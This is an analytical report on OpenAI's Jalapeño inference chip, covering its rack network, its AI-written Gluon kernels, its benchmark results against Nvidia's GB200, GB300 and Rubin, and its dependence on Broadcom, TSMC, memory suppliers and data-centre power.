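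The remaining eight links provide 200 GB/s to a wider network of up to 16 racks, or 2,048 chips. This traffic goes by copper cable to two more switch trays, then leaves the rack by optical fibre. Shan and colleagues think it also passes through optical circuit switches, which redirect the light without converting it into an electrical signal.

OpenAI provided more bandwidth within the rack than across the wider network because different ways of splitting a model need different amounts of communication. In tensor parallelism, several chips share every matrix and must combine their partial results repeatedly in each layer. In expert parallelism, each chip holds some of a model's experts, and each token's data goes only to the chips whose experts it uses. The rack network suits tensor parallelism, and the slower, wider network is meant for expert parallelism.

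A network this large may be useful because KV caches can fill a rack's memory even when the model's weights fit easily. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 20 trillion parameters would take up about 10 TB of a rack's nearly 28 TB. If its cache needed about 0.33 MB per token, as Llama 3 70B's does, a conversation of four million tokens would take up 1.3 TB, and the remaining space would hold only 13 such conversations. Newer models often compress their caches, which would make room for more. Shan and colleagues estimate that the network makes up only about 10% of the system's cost, and regard it as a fairly cheap way to prepare for larger models and longer contexts.

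### Prefill and decode on the same chips

According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, even when both groups use identical hardware. Each group can use the batch size that suits its phase, and one user's long prompt doesn't delay the next token for other users on the same chip.

OpenAI runs both phases on the same chips. Its argument for doing so starts by dividing the work in a request into prefill, drafting and checking. Drafting and checking are the two steps of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those that match its own output. In the example on OpenAI's slides, seven passes of the draft model and one of the large model produce up to eight tokens. Prefill needs arithmetic, drafting needs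 very low latency, and checking needs memory bandwidth and bursts of communication.

The proportions of prefill and decode work change with the traffic. Suppose an operator divides 100 chips equally between the two, and demand then shifts so that prefill needs 30 chips and decode needs 70. The 50 decode chips can do only 71% of the decode work, while 20 prefill chips stand idle. A shared pool could do all the work. Separation would have to make each decode chip 40% faster to match the shared pool.

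Idle chips also waste power, because their memory, network links and other parts draw some even without work. A Jalapeño chip switches off the parts that a phase does not need. OpenAI still pays for silicon that is switched off much of the time, including many of the multipliers during decode. This tradeoff makes more sense for a company short of electricity than for one whose main problem is the price of chips.

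Sharing chips also avoids moving the KV cache, which saves a modest amount of time. For Llama 3 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens, the cache is 42.9 GB. If eight chips each sent their part at 200 GB/s, the transfer would take about 27 milliseconds, once per request. Shan and colleagues think avoiding the transfer mainly reduces power use and delay, and note that an operator willing to move some caches can keep its hardware busier.

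Speculative decoding is a better reason to keep work on the same chips. The draft model and the large model take turns every few tokens, so a delay between them recurs throughout the answer. Running both on the same chips lets them exchange guesses quickly. OpenAI had not yet used speculative decoding in the results it published in August.

Separating prefill from decode can still be the better choice where demand is large, stable and predictable. An operator with identical chips can also move some of them between the two phases when traffic changes, though this causes some disruption. The case against separation is therefore strongest for operators who would buy different chips for each phase. They cannot turn a prefill chip into a decode chip two years later, when agents have changed the mix of prompts and answers. OpenAI has avoided that risk and could still separate the phases later through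 software.

### Gluon and the kernels

OpenAI programs Jalapeño in Gluon, its own language for writing kernels. Gluon extends Triton, an earlier OpenAI language for GPUs, with more direct control over the hardware. Its most distinctive feature is the layout, a mathematical description of which piece of hardware holds each element of an array. Layouts let a programmer state exactly where the weights and the cache should go among the chip's 64 separate slices of memory.

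The programmer also decides which core runs each task. A GPU normally has a hardware scheduler that assigns small blocks of work to whichever cores are free. On Jalapeño, each Gluon program stays on one physical core and works through the tasks the programmer assigned to it. This avoids the scheduler's delays, but the programmer has to balance the work across cores.

OpenAI has taken the idea further with what its engineers call a gigakernel, a single program that contains the whole loop for producing tokens. Without one, the host processor has to start each operation separately. If a model needed 300 operations per token and each took 3 microseconds to start, that would add 0.9 milliseconds to every token. A gigakernel removes most of that delay, but it is a large program to write and debug.

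Kernels for Jalapeño resemble assembly code, the most detailed kind of programming. Some run to about 3,000 lines, and every new family of models needs new kernels. This much difficult code would normally be a serious weakness in a new chip, since few people know how to program it, so OpenAI has AI write most of it.

The first large test involved OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, three open-weight models that were not in the original production plan. OpenAI says its team, using Codex with GPT-Astra, brought all three to high performance within two months. DeepSeek R1 was a particularly useful test because it compresses its KV cache with multi-head latent attention, for which OpenAI had no kernels. According to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote efficient kernels for it without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

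An AI system can try many versions of a kernel if it can check them reliably. OpenAI starts with a correct kernel and has the system look for faster versions. Automated checks catch errors, detailed traces from the chip show where a kernel loses time, and a simulator called chilisim predicts performance to within 5% of measurements on real hardware. At some operating points, throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks.

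The AI-written code ran selected parts of GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts. OpenAI notes that this speedup does not apply to the whole model. If those parts took 60% of the running time, for example, the whole model would run about 1.25 to 1.36 times as fast.

Shan and colleagues call the software "already proven", while TechInsights considers it a weak point. OpenAI's August statement is closer to TechInsights' view, since it lists maturing the software and validating more models among the tasks left before deployment. Three models running well in a laboratory are strong evidence that Codex can write fast kernels, but a service with millions of users also needs software that routes requests, manages caches across many conversations and recovers when a tray fails.

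### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI said in its launch statement that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development cycle for any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with Ho, Lorica (2026) mentioned having heard figures of nine, 16 and 19 months.

The nine-month and 16-month figures both end at tape-out but start at different points. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, and Jon Peddie Research's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño update* also gives a mid-2024 start. According to ServeTheHome, the nine months start with the first RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes a circuit's behaviour in enough detail for software to turn it into logic gates. That puts the first RTL in about February 2025.

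In between, OpenAI assembled a team and worked out what to build. Its timeline shows an architecture concept in late 2024. Nine months is therefore a fair figure for the detailed design, but 16 months is a better estimate for a company starting from nothing. Shan and colleagues consider even 16 months extremely fast.

A chip also needs considerable work after tape-out before it becomes a working product. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* pointed out at the launch that the remaining work included testing the silicon, raising the share of usable chips, integrating the system and maturing the software. The period from mid-2024 to the first planned deployment at the end of 2026 is about two and a half years.

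### What AI contributed to the design

OpenAI used its models on the circuits as well as the kernels. At Hot Chips, the company said AI assistance had made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the vector engine 8% smaller. It also reported a 56% gain over a human-designed baseline for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. If matrix engines filled 40% of the compute die, making them 10% smaller would free 4% of the die. OpenAI says it used such savings to fit in more computing power without delaying the chip.

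Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not specify the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind the area figures, which makes the figures hard to compare with those for other designs. They add that the smaller blocks also improved in speed and power.

AI's effect on the schedule is harder to measure, because no one has designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Chip designers usually have to make many decisions early, since each change means repeating simulations, checks and layout work. OpenAI used an internal model and XLS, a language for describing hardware, to speed up this work, and made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Shan and colleagues also attribute the speed to heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, and Broadcom brought long experience of turning designs into chips.

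OpenAI has since applied the same methods to other hardware. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) described improvements to processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and significant gains on AMD's hardware. The work with AMD is an early example of OpenAI sharing its design expertise with another chip company, as Brockman had suggested it could.

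## What the August 2026 tests of Jalapeño measured

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño on 25 August 2026. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that runs open-weight models on many kinds of accelerator and plots the total work each system does against the speed each user gets. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the benchmark as open-source and continuously updated.

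Each request was a separate conversation, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. OpenAI ran GPT-OSS 120B (120 billion parameters), DeepSeek R1 (670 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion). It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B and with the newer GB300 on the other two models. Both Nvidia systems are racks with 72 Blackwell GPUs each. None of the systems used speculative decoding, so each pass through a model produced one token per user.

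Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They also confirmed that the models running on Jalapeño scored as well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as they do on Nvidia's chips. This matters because a chip can gain speed by using less precise arithmetic that makes the answers worse.

| Model and comparison system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Lowest end-to-end latency | Shortest time between tokens |
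|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, against GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 s against 1.80 s | 0.69 ms against 1.87 ms |
| DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 s against 5.99 s | 1.43 ms against 5.90 ms |
| Kimi K2.5, against GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 s against 5.31 s | 1.44 ms against 5.48 ms |

Jalapeño won every comparison in the table. Its efficiency lead was smallest on the largest model. OpenAI says the lead widened again on its own frontier models, but gave no figures for them.

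The throughput column counts "mixed" tokens, both those read from prompts and those written in answers. About eight in nine are prompt tokens, so these figures depend heavily on prefill. The other two columns mostly reflect decode. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño finished a request 4.3 seconds sooner than GB300, almost entirely because the time between tokens was shorter. An agent that took 50 such steps in a row would need about 80 seconds on Jalapeño and five minutes on GB300.

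No user gets the best figure in every column at once, since peak throughput takes large batches and the shortest delays take small ones.

### Per kilowatt and per chip

OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for GB200 and 1,400 W for GB300. Multiplying by the same rating gives the throughput per chip. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handles about 13,700 tokens a second (19,641 per kW × 0.7 kW), and GB300 handles about 16,500 (11,781 per kW × 1.4 kW).

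| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per chip | Nvidia, tokens per second per chip | Jalapeño relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | 11% more |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | 17% less |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | 23% less |

A GB300 chip has twice Jalapeño's power rating, so Jalapeño would need to be twice as efficient to match it chip for chip. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* describes "a certain degree of cherry-picking" in the choice of measure. But OpenAI says openly that it considers power the more useful standard, and Nvidia agrees in its article *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*.

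Which measure matters more depends on the operator's constraints. Handling a billion tokens a second on DeepSeek R1 would take about 72,700 Jalapeño chips with a combined rating of 51 MW, or 60,600 GB300 chips rated at 85 MW in total. An operator with a fixed grid connection would prefer Jalapeño, while one with a limited supply of chips, or a fixed cost to install and connect each chip, has reason to prefer the GB300.

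Per-chip comparisons also depend on what counts as a chip. A GB300 package contains two large compute dies and Jalapeño contains one, so Jalapeño does more work per die. If factory capacity for large dies were the bottleneck, Jalapeño would again have the advantage.

TechRadar points out that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS. Results from MLPerf, MLCommons's industry benchmark, allow a rough estimate. In NVIDIA's table of these results, 72 GB300 chips produce 1.31 times as many tokens a second on GPT-OSS as 72 GB200 chips when there is no speed requirement. GB300 has a higher power rating, so it produces only about 13% more tokens per kilowatt. If the same held on InferenceX, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt would shrink from 1.9 times to about 1.7, and GB300 would do more work per chip than Jalapeño on this model too.

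Jalapeño drew no more than 550 W in the tests. Using that figure instead of its rated power would raise its DeepSeek R1 result to 25,000 tokens per second per kilowatt, but OpenAI gave no measured power for Blackwell for comparison. A data centre must also power the host processors, switches and cooling, and counting these lowers the result. At 1.25 kW for each accelerator in the rack pair, it falls to 11,000. If a GB300 rack needed 1.9 kW for each of its GPUs, its result would be 8,700, and Jalapeño's lead would be 1.3 times instead of 1.7.

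Shan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting all the power a site must provide. On that basis, they find Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios, even when the Blackwell systems use speculative decoding and Jalapeño does not.

### The 104-fold figure

OpenAI reported that Jalapeño handled 104 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt as GB300 on DeepSeek R1 (12,258 versus 118). Both figures are for a speed of 169 tokens per second for each user, the highest that GB300 reached in the test.

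GB300's figure works out at 165 tokens a second per GPU, about 1% of its peak. A single request of about 9,000 tokens that takes 5.99 seconds amounts to 1,500 tokens a second, so the result is what one user would get with eight or nine GPUs to themselves. Jalapeño served roughly five or six users on each chip at the same speed and kept 62% of its peak throughput.

A GPU's total throughput falls steeply as the speed for each user rises. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The articles compare the slower setting to a bus and the faster one to a race car. In those terms, the 104-fold figure compares a half-full bus with a race car on passengers carried per litre of fuel.

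The ratio therefore depends on the speed chosen. On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño leads GB300 by 1.5 times at peak throughput and by 56 times at 182 tokens a second, GB300's limit on that model. Shan and colleagues put the lead at more than nine times at 100 tokens a second. Just above 182 tokens a second, the ratio would be infinite because GB300 would have no result.

The limit can change. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) shows GB300 reaching 300 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek R1, with requests of the same length. An operator who wanted 169 tokens a second from GB300 would be unlikely to leave speculative decoding off and give each user eight GPUs.

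Better software can also raise the limit. An eight-GPU server with Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip, has 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The open model GLM-5 has to read about 21 GB of weights per token at 4-bit precision, so bandwidth alone would allow about 3,000 tokens a second. Conventional software is far slower because it loses time starting thousands of separate kernels.

A GPU program called TileRT runs the whole decode phase as one continuous kernel, much as OpenAI's gigakernel does. SemiAnalysis measured 340 tokens a second on a server running TileRT, compared with a previous best of 181 on GB300. TileRT can serve only one request at a time per server and supports very few models, so it does not match Jalapeño's throughput. But its speed suggests that part of Jalapeño's advantage at high speeds comes from software that GPUs could also use.

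A large advantage remains at speeds that customers will pay for. Providers charge extra for "fast modes", and they can offer them much more cheaply on a chip that keeps most of its throughput in such a mode.

### The comparison with Rubin

OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Rubin, as TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* noted. Rubin is the more natural comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, and its first systems were reaching customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair".

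They made their own comparison, using Rubin results CoreWeave published in July for DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt. Per dollar of total ownership cost, which includes hardware, electricity and the data centre, the two were about equal. If both findings hold at the same speed, Jalapeño must cost more to own per megawatt than Rubin, by roughly the same proportion as its extra output.

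CoreWeave ran Rubin with speculative decoding and separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. Jalapeño used neither. Shan and colleagues say speculative decoding typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, and they expect Jalapeño to beat Rubin on cost once OpenAI adds it.

The saving depends on how many of the draft model's guesses the large model accepts. Suppose there are three guesses per pass, each with an 80% chance of being right if those before it were. The large model also supplies one token of its own, so the average number of tokens per pass is

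1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95

If drafting and checking make each pass take 20% longer, the user gets tokens about 2.5 times as fast. DeepSeek R1 has a built-in drafting module, and engineers call this version of the technique multi-token prediction.

Checking drafted tokens adds little time only while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. At 13.4 petaflops and 15.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, Jalapeño can do about 870 operations per byte fetched. Each token needs two operations per weight, and a 4-bit weight is half a byte, so the chip can apply each weight to about 218 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. With 40 users and four tokens each, the chip processes 160 tokens per pass, and checking adds almost no time. With 200 users, it processes 800, and the pass takes about 3.7 times as long but produces only 2.95 times as many tokens, so generation is slower than without drafting.

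This calculation leaves out the KV cache and assumes that every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model could serve more users before reaching the limit, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. Still, speculative decoding will probably help Jalapeño most at high speeds, where the chip already does well, and least at peak throughput. It also doesn't speed up prefill, so if decode took 70% of a chip's time and became three times as fast, the chip would handle only 1.9 times as many requests.

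Rubin's results will improve too. CoreWeave announced 10 times the tokens per megawatt of GB200, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that the GB200 results were from 2025. Rubin's lead over GB300 with July 2026 software was about two times at speeds up to 100 tokens a second and peaked at about four times around 200. Their headline figure of 5.4 times has the same weakness as OpenAI's figure of 104. They say it comes from a speed of 300 tokens a second, where GB300 is at the last, barely viable point on its curve.

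Shan and colleagues defend comparing the two new chips at a similar age, since Rubin taped out in October 2025 and Jalapeño a month later. This is a fair way to judge the engineering, but it is less helpful to a buyer, because most Jalapeño chips are not due until the end of 2027, and Nvidia will have had another year to tune Rubin by then.

In MLPerf results from September 2026, Rubin achieved up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. That multiple matches Rubin's result on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, under the strictest time limit. Its lead on DeepSeek R1 was smaller. The figures below are NVIDIA's system totals divided by the number of GPUs.

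| DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf | Rubin, tokens per second per GPU | GB300, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 16,400 | 9,400 | 1.7 |
| Up to 80 ms per token | 16,300 | 7,000 | 2.3 |
| Up to 15 ms per token | 9,100 | 3,600 | 2.5 |

A Rubin package has two compute dies rated at 900 to 1,150 W each, or 1,800 to 2,300 W in total. With no time limit, it therefore does about 1.1 to 1.4 times as much work per rated watt as GB300. At its peak on InferenceX, Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much as GB300. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different requests, but it is consistent with SemiAnalysis's finding that Jalapeño leads on power efficiency. The same comparison puts the work done by one Rubin package at about twice that of one Jalapeño.

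### Agent sessions and larger models

OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño especially for interactive agents, but the August test resembles a chatbot answering one question about a long document. SemiAnalysis had released a more realistic benchmark the day before. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes this benchmark, which replays 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and keeps the original timing.

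| | InferenceX test used for Jalapeño | AgentX, on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | About 8,000 | 88,000 at the median, 675,000 at the 99th percentile |
| Output tokens per request | About 1,000 | 413 at the median, 8,600 at the 99th percentile |
| Earlier text to reuse | None | Often more than 95% of the input |

An agent adds a little text at each step and sends the whole history back to the model. If the system still has the KV cache for 95% of an 88,000-token input, the work shifts from arithmetic towards memory. The system has to process only 4,400 new tokens, about half as many as in the August test, but it has to store a cache 11 times as long and read that cache to generate each token of the answer.

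Jalapeño's hardware may suit this. It has less memory per chip than GB300 (216 GB against 288 GB) but more per kilowatt of rated power (309 GB against 206 GB). Memory capacity made a clear difference in AgentX. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, servers with Nvidia's B300 read 91% of the needed cache entries from the GPUs' own memory. B200 servers, which have less memory, read 73% from it, even though they handled about half as many sessions. They had to fetch many of the rest from slower memory.

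The software is harder to predict. A serving system has to track which chips hold each session's cache and send the session's next request to them. In one GB200 configuration running the model MiniMax M3, requests often went to the wrong group of chips. The system reused only 29% of earlier text when it could have reused 96%, so it processed about 18 times as much text as necessary. The August test could not reveal such a fault because its requests had no earlier text to reuse.

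Good results on short requests have not always carried over to long agent sessions. AMD's MI355X accelerator could run Kimi K3 on short, single requests from the day the model came out, but Quilici and colleagues found the standard open-source software for it "completely unusable" on long agent sessions during the first week. OpenAI has far more experience serving agents than most chip companies, but nearly all of that experience is on other companies' hardware.

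Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also larger than any model in OpenAI's test, with 2.8 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4-bit precision, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,490 GB, enough to fill seven Jalapeño chips. A tray of eight could hold them, leaving around 240 GB to be shared by all users' caches. Serving many long sessions would require spreading the model over several trays and relying more on the network. The team had begun spreading models across trays by August, going from 8 chips per model to 32 in eight days.

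The nearest thing to a public test of OpenAI's closed models was a demonstration for SemiAnalysis. Engineers ran Codex on an internal model nicknamed "5.3 Codex Spark", which produced a token every 1.2 milliseconds, or about 830 a second. The demonstration showed how fast one user can get an answer, but not how many users a rack can serve at that speed.

Nvidia reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on agent sessions, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. Like the 104-fold figure, this is the ratio at one chosen speed, and it may be high largely because GB300 is running close to its limit. Rubin's lead on short requests was much smaller, at two- to fourfold. If long sessions do favour Rubin that much, Jalapeño would need a similar improvement over its August results to stay ahead per megawatt. OpenAI has published no AgentX figures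 that would show whether it does.

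## Which layers OpenAI owns and which it buys

OpenAI once considered manufacturing its chips as well as designing them, and looked at raising capital for a network of foundries, or chip factories, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). By October 2024 it had dropped the idea for the time being because the foundries would cost too much and take too long to build.

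Rumours of an OpenAI chip began in late 2023, and reports of talks with chip designers followed in July 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. Reuters reported that by October 2024 OpenAI had a chip team of about 20 people, led by engineers who had built TPUs at Google, including Thomas Norrie and Richard Ho. The team had worked with Broadcom for months on an inference chip and had secured capacity through Broadcom to make it at TSMC in 2026.

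OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so outside investors would have had to pay for any factories. OpenAI would also have had to keep those factories busy with one family of chips, whereas a contract manufacturer such as TSMC spreads the cost of a factory over many customers.

The more modest plan stayed on schedule. Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in the quarter ended 2 August 2026, according to its September earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

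### The agreement with Broadcom

On 13 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. Deployment was to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029, in OpenAI's own facilities and in partners' data centres. The American Bazaar reported that the companies had already been working together for 18 months. In a podcast released with the news, Altman said OpenAI was designing whole systems because they had become so complex that "you need the whole thing".

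The two companies already had agreements on developing and supplying the accelerators, but for the racks they had signed only a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the final contract. OpenAI said the deal had no investment or stock component. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD.

Part of the plan has since become more definite. VectorShift's (2026) summary of Broadcom's spring results lists 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027 among Broadcom's contractual agreements. Broadcom's role also seems to have narrowed. In October 2025 it planned to deploy complete racks, but in June 2026 Value the Markets reported that it would supply customers with only chips instead of the integrated systems it had planned. In its launch statement that month, OpenAI assigned the boards and racks to Celestica.

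### Ten gigawatts in chips

At about 160 kW for a rack pair with 128 chips, and six memory stacks per chip, gigawatts convert into hardware as follows.

| Power of the racks | Rack pairs | Jalapeño chips | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 625 | 80,000 | 480,000 |
| 1 GW | 6,250 | 800,000 | 4.8 million |
| 1.3 GW | 8,125 | 1.04 million | 6.2 million |
| 10 GW | 62,500 | 8 million | 48 million |

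These are upper limits. The site must reserve about 180 kW for each pair, because the host rack can draw more than it usually does. If cooling and other overheads add 20%, each pair takes up 216 kW of the site's capacity, and one gigawatt can power about 590,000 chips instead of 800,000.

The last row is also unlikely to describe what OpenAI builds, since the 10 gigawatts will include later generations of chips. If a successor does three times the work of Jalapeño on twice the power, a gigawatt powers half as many chips but does 50% more work. Gigawatts are therefore a poor measure of how much AI OpenAI can run, though they are useful for estimating the electricity and building space it needs.

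### From the design to the rack

The table shows OpenAI's position in each layer. The last column is a judgement about how hard it would be to change suppliers, based on the evidence below.

| Layer | Main supplier | OpenAI's position | Difficulty of replacing the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture, kernels and models | OpenAI | Designs | Does not apply |
| Physical implementation | Broadcom | Buys | Very high within a generation, lower between generations |
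| Manufacture | TSMC | Buys through Broadcom | Very high |
| High-bandwidth memory | Probably Samsung | Buys, probably through Broadcom | High during the shortage |
| Network chips | Broadcom | Buys | Moderate |
| Host processors | AMD | Buys | Low |
| Boards and racks | Celestica | Designs jointly and buys | Moderate |
| Data centres | Microsoft and other hosts | Mostly rents, and is developing a campus in Georgia | Moderate, but slow |
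| Electricity | Utilities and site developers | Buys | High once it has chosen a site |
| Finance | Outside investors | Will probably need them for much of the hardware | Depends on OpenAI's revenue |

Broadcom has more influence over the chip itself than any other supplier. It prepares the layout for the factory and contributes its own circuits, which Reuters described as the parts that move information on and off a chip quickly. On the September call, Broadcom's Hock Tan also listed links between chips, high-bandwidth memory integration and advanced packaging among the company's strengths.

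If OpenAI took the finished layout to another company, it would have to replace Broadcom's circuits and repeat much of the physical design. Jalapeño's detailed design took nine months with Broadcom's help, so changing partners halfway through a generation could easily cause a year's delay.

A new chip generation offers a better opportunity to switch. Tan warned that switching then is difficult too. He pointed out that Broadcom was already shipping its version of Google's latest TPU, while the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek had started its version earlier and was not yet shipping it. Tan has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving. His example also shows that a large customer can work with two design partners at once and compare them.

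OpenAI may be starting to do something similar. In September 2026 it disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, and Broadcom's shares fell, according to *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan asked whether Samsung had taken any of Broadcom's business. Samsung makes memory and manufactures other companies' chips, so the partnership could cover either. Broadcom had said a week earlier that it was developing the second and third generations of OpenAI's chip, so a quick replacement is unlikely.

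**TSMC** would be even harder to replace. Jalapeño's compute die is about as large as standard chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure, and a 300-millimetre silicon wafer holds about 60 dies of that size. One gigawatt of Jalapeño takes about 13,000 wafers if every die works, or 19,000 if 70% do. Rubin's compute dies are similar in size and come from the same generation of TSMC's process, as Shan and colleagues note, so OpenAI is competing with Nvidia for the same kind of factory capacity. If OpenAI switched foundries, it and Broadcom would have to redo the layout to meet the new foundry's design rules.

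Buying through Broadcom helps OpenAI get supply. Broadcom has secured enough for about $115 billion of AI chip sales in its 2027 financial year, and OpenAI could hardly have got similar priority with a single first-generation chip. But OpenAI shares that supply with five other customers. Broadcom expects Anthropic, a rival AI company, to deploy 5 gigawatts of its chips in 2027, nearly four times as much as OpenAI. Tan said demand for the year already exceeds the forecast. If wafers run short, Broadcom will have to decide which customers wait.

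The **memory** supplier is harder to identify. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies Jalapeño's HBM4. They calculate that it transfers 10 gigabits a second per pin, slightly more than the 9.6 in Nvidia's Rubin. Slower memory from another supplier would reduce the chip's bandwidth, the resource decode depends on most.

It is also not entirely clear who buys the memory. Millward (2026) writes in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers. Yet Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the growing memory content of its accelerators was lowering its profit margin, and Tan included high-bandwidth memory in the company's supply chain. The simplest explanation is that Broadcom buys the memory stacks in the package and charges customers for them. In that case, OpenAI would pay more for the chip when memory prices rise.

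Broadcom also supplies the **network**, which runs on Ethernet. Many companies support that standard, so OpenAI has more choice than it would with a proprietary network. However, OpenAI designed the rack around switches with the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, and if it used slower switches, it would need more of them and would have to rewire the rack. If Shan and colleagues are right about the wider network, each rack pair uses ten Tomahawk 6 chips, or 62,500 per gigawatt. An analyst on the September call had heard that the chip was almost sold out. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said nearly all the large AI companies use it, including some that buy their accelerators elsewhere.

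The **host processors** are the easiest part to replace, even though a gigawatt of rack pairs needs about 200,000 of them. They do ordinary server work, and the system already supports Nvidia's Vera as an alternative to AMD's chips, though choosing Vera would increase OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia.

**Celestica** is in between. Other electronics manufacturers can assemble servers, but each Jalapeño rack has more than 8,000 pairs of copper wires connecting its chips to the switches. A new manufacturer would need to reproduce this wiring and test it before shipping thousands of racks. OpenAI worked on the system design, which should make Celestica easier to replace than Broadcom.

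OpenAI now controls what the chip does but has less control over how many chips it gets. Almost every chip depends on Broadcom, TSMC and a memory maker having capacity at the same time, and any one of them can hold up the other two. Broadcom is trying to remove one bottleneck itself, the supply of substrates, which are the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the larger board beneath it. It plans to start using a substrate factory in Singapore in its 2027 financial year.

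### Buildings and electricity

Microsoft is the only host that Broadcom named at Jalapeño's launch, when Tan spoke of deploying gigawatt-scale data centres "with Microsoft and other partners" from 2026. Microsoft also designs accelerators, so it would be hosting an alternative to its own product. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI is working with neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI.

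A pair of Jalapeño racks draws about as much power as a double-width Nvidia GB300 rack. Data centres that can power and cool Nvidia's recent racks should therefore be able to host Jalapeño without a complete redesign, which gives OpenAI many existing operators to approach. But operators with spare space and power are hard to find, and preparing a new building takes much longer than signing a lease.

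OpenAI is also developing a site itself, a data-centre campus in Effingham County, Georgia, called Project Camellia, which it announced in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, the company is designing the project and contracting for 3.2 gigawatts from Georgia Power. The electricity will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (Lannigan, 2026) reports that the site covers 1,400 acres and that county leaders expect up to 1,000 permanent jobs.

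*Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) also reports the $20 billion price, which works out to $6.25 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom's chips alone cost roughly twice that per gigawatt, so the price is too low to fill the campus with current accelerators. It probably covers mainly land, buildings and electrical equipment, or only the first phases.

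Camellia gives OpenAI more control over the building than a lease would. OpenAI could plan the cooling, power supply and layout for its own racks before construction starts. The electricity still comes from one regulated utility, and OpenAI cannot move the site if the connection is late. OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electrical service the campus needs, so that local households do not subsidize the campus.

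OpenAI has also agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. In November 2026, it launched a programme under which Camellia would offer up to 1,000 megawatts of flexible demand, Newsroom America reported. This is almost a third of the campus's planned supply, but it need not reduce computing much. If the grid needed the full reduction for 100 hours a year, a campus that otherwise ran at full power would lose less than half a percent of its annual electricity. Batch jobs could wait a few hours, or OpenAI could send users' requests to other sites.

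Camellia's schedule limits how much it can help Jalapeño. Its first electricity arrives in 2028, and the last arrives three years after the target date for the 10 gigawatts. So the chips Broadcom delivers in 2027 will have to go elsewhere, mostly into other companies' buildings.

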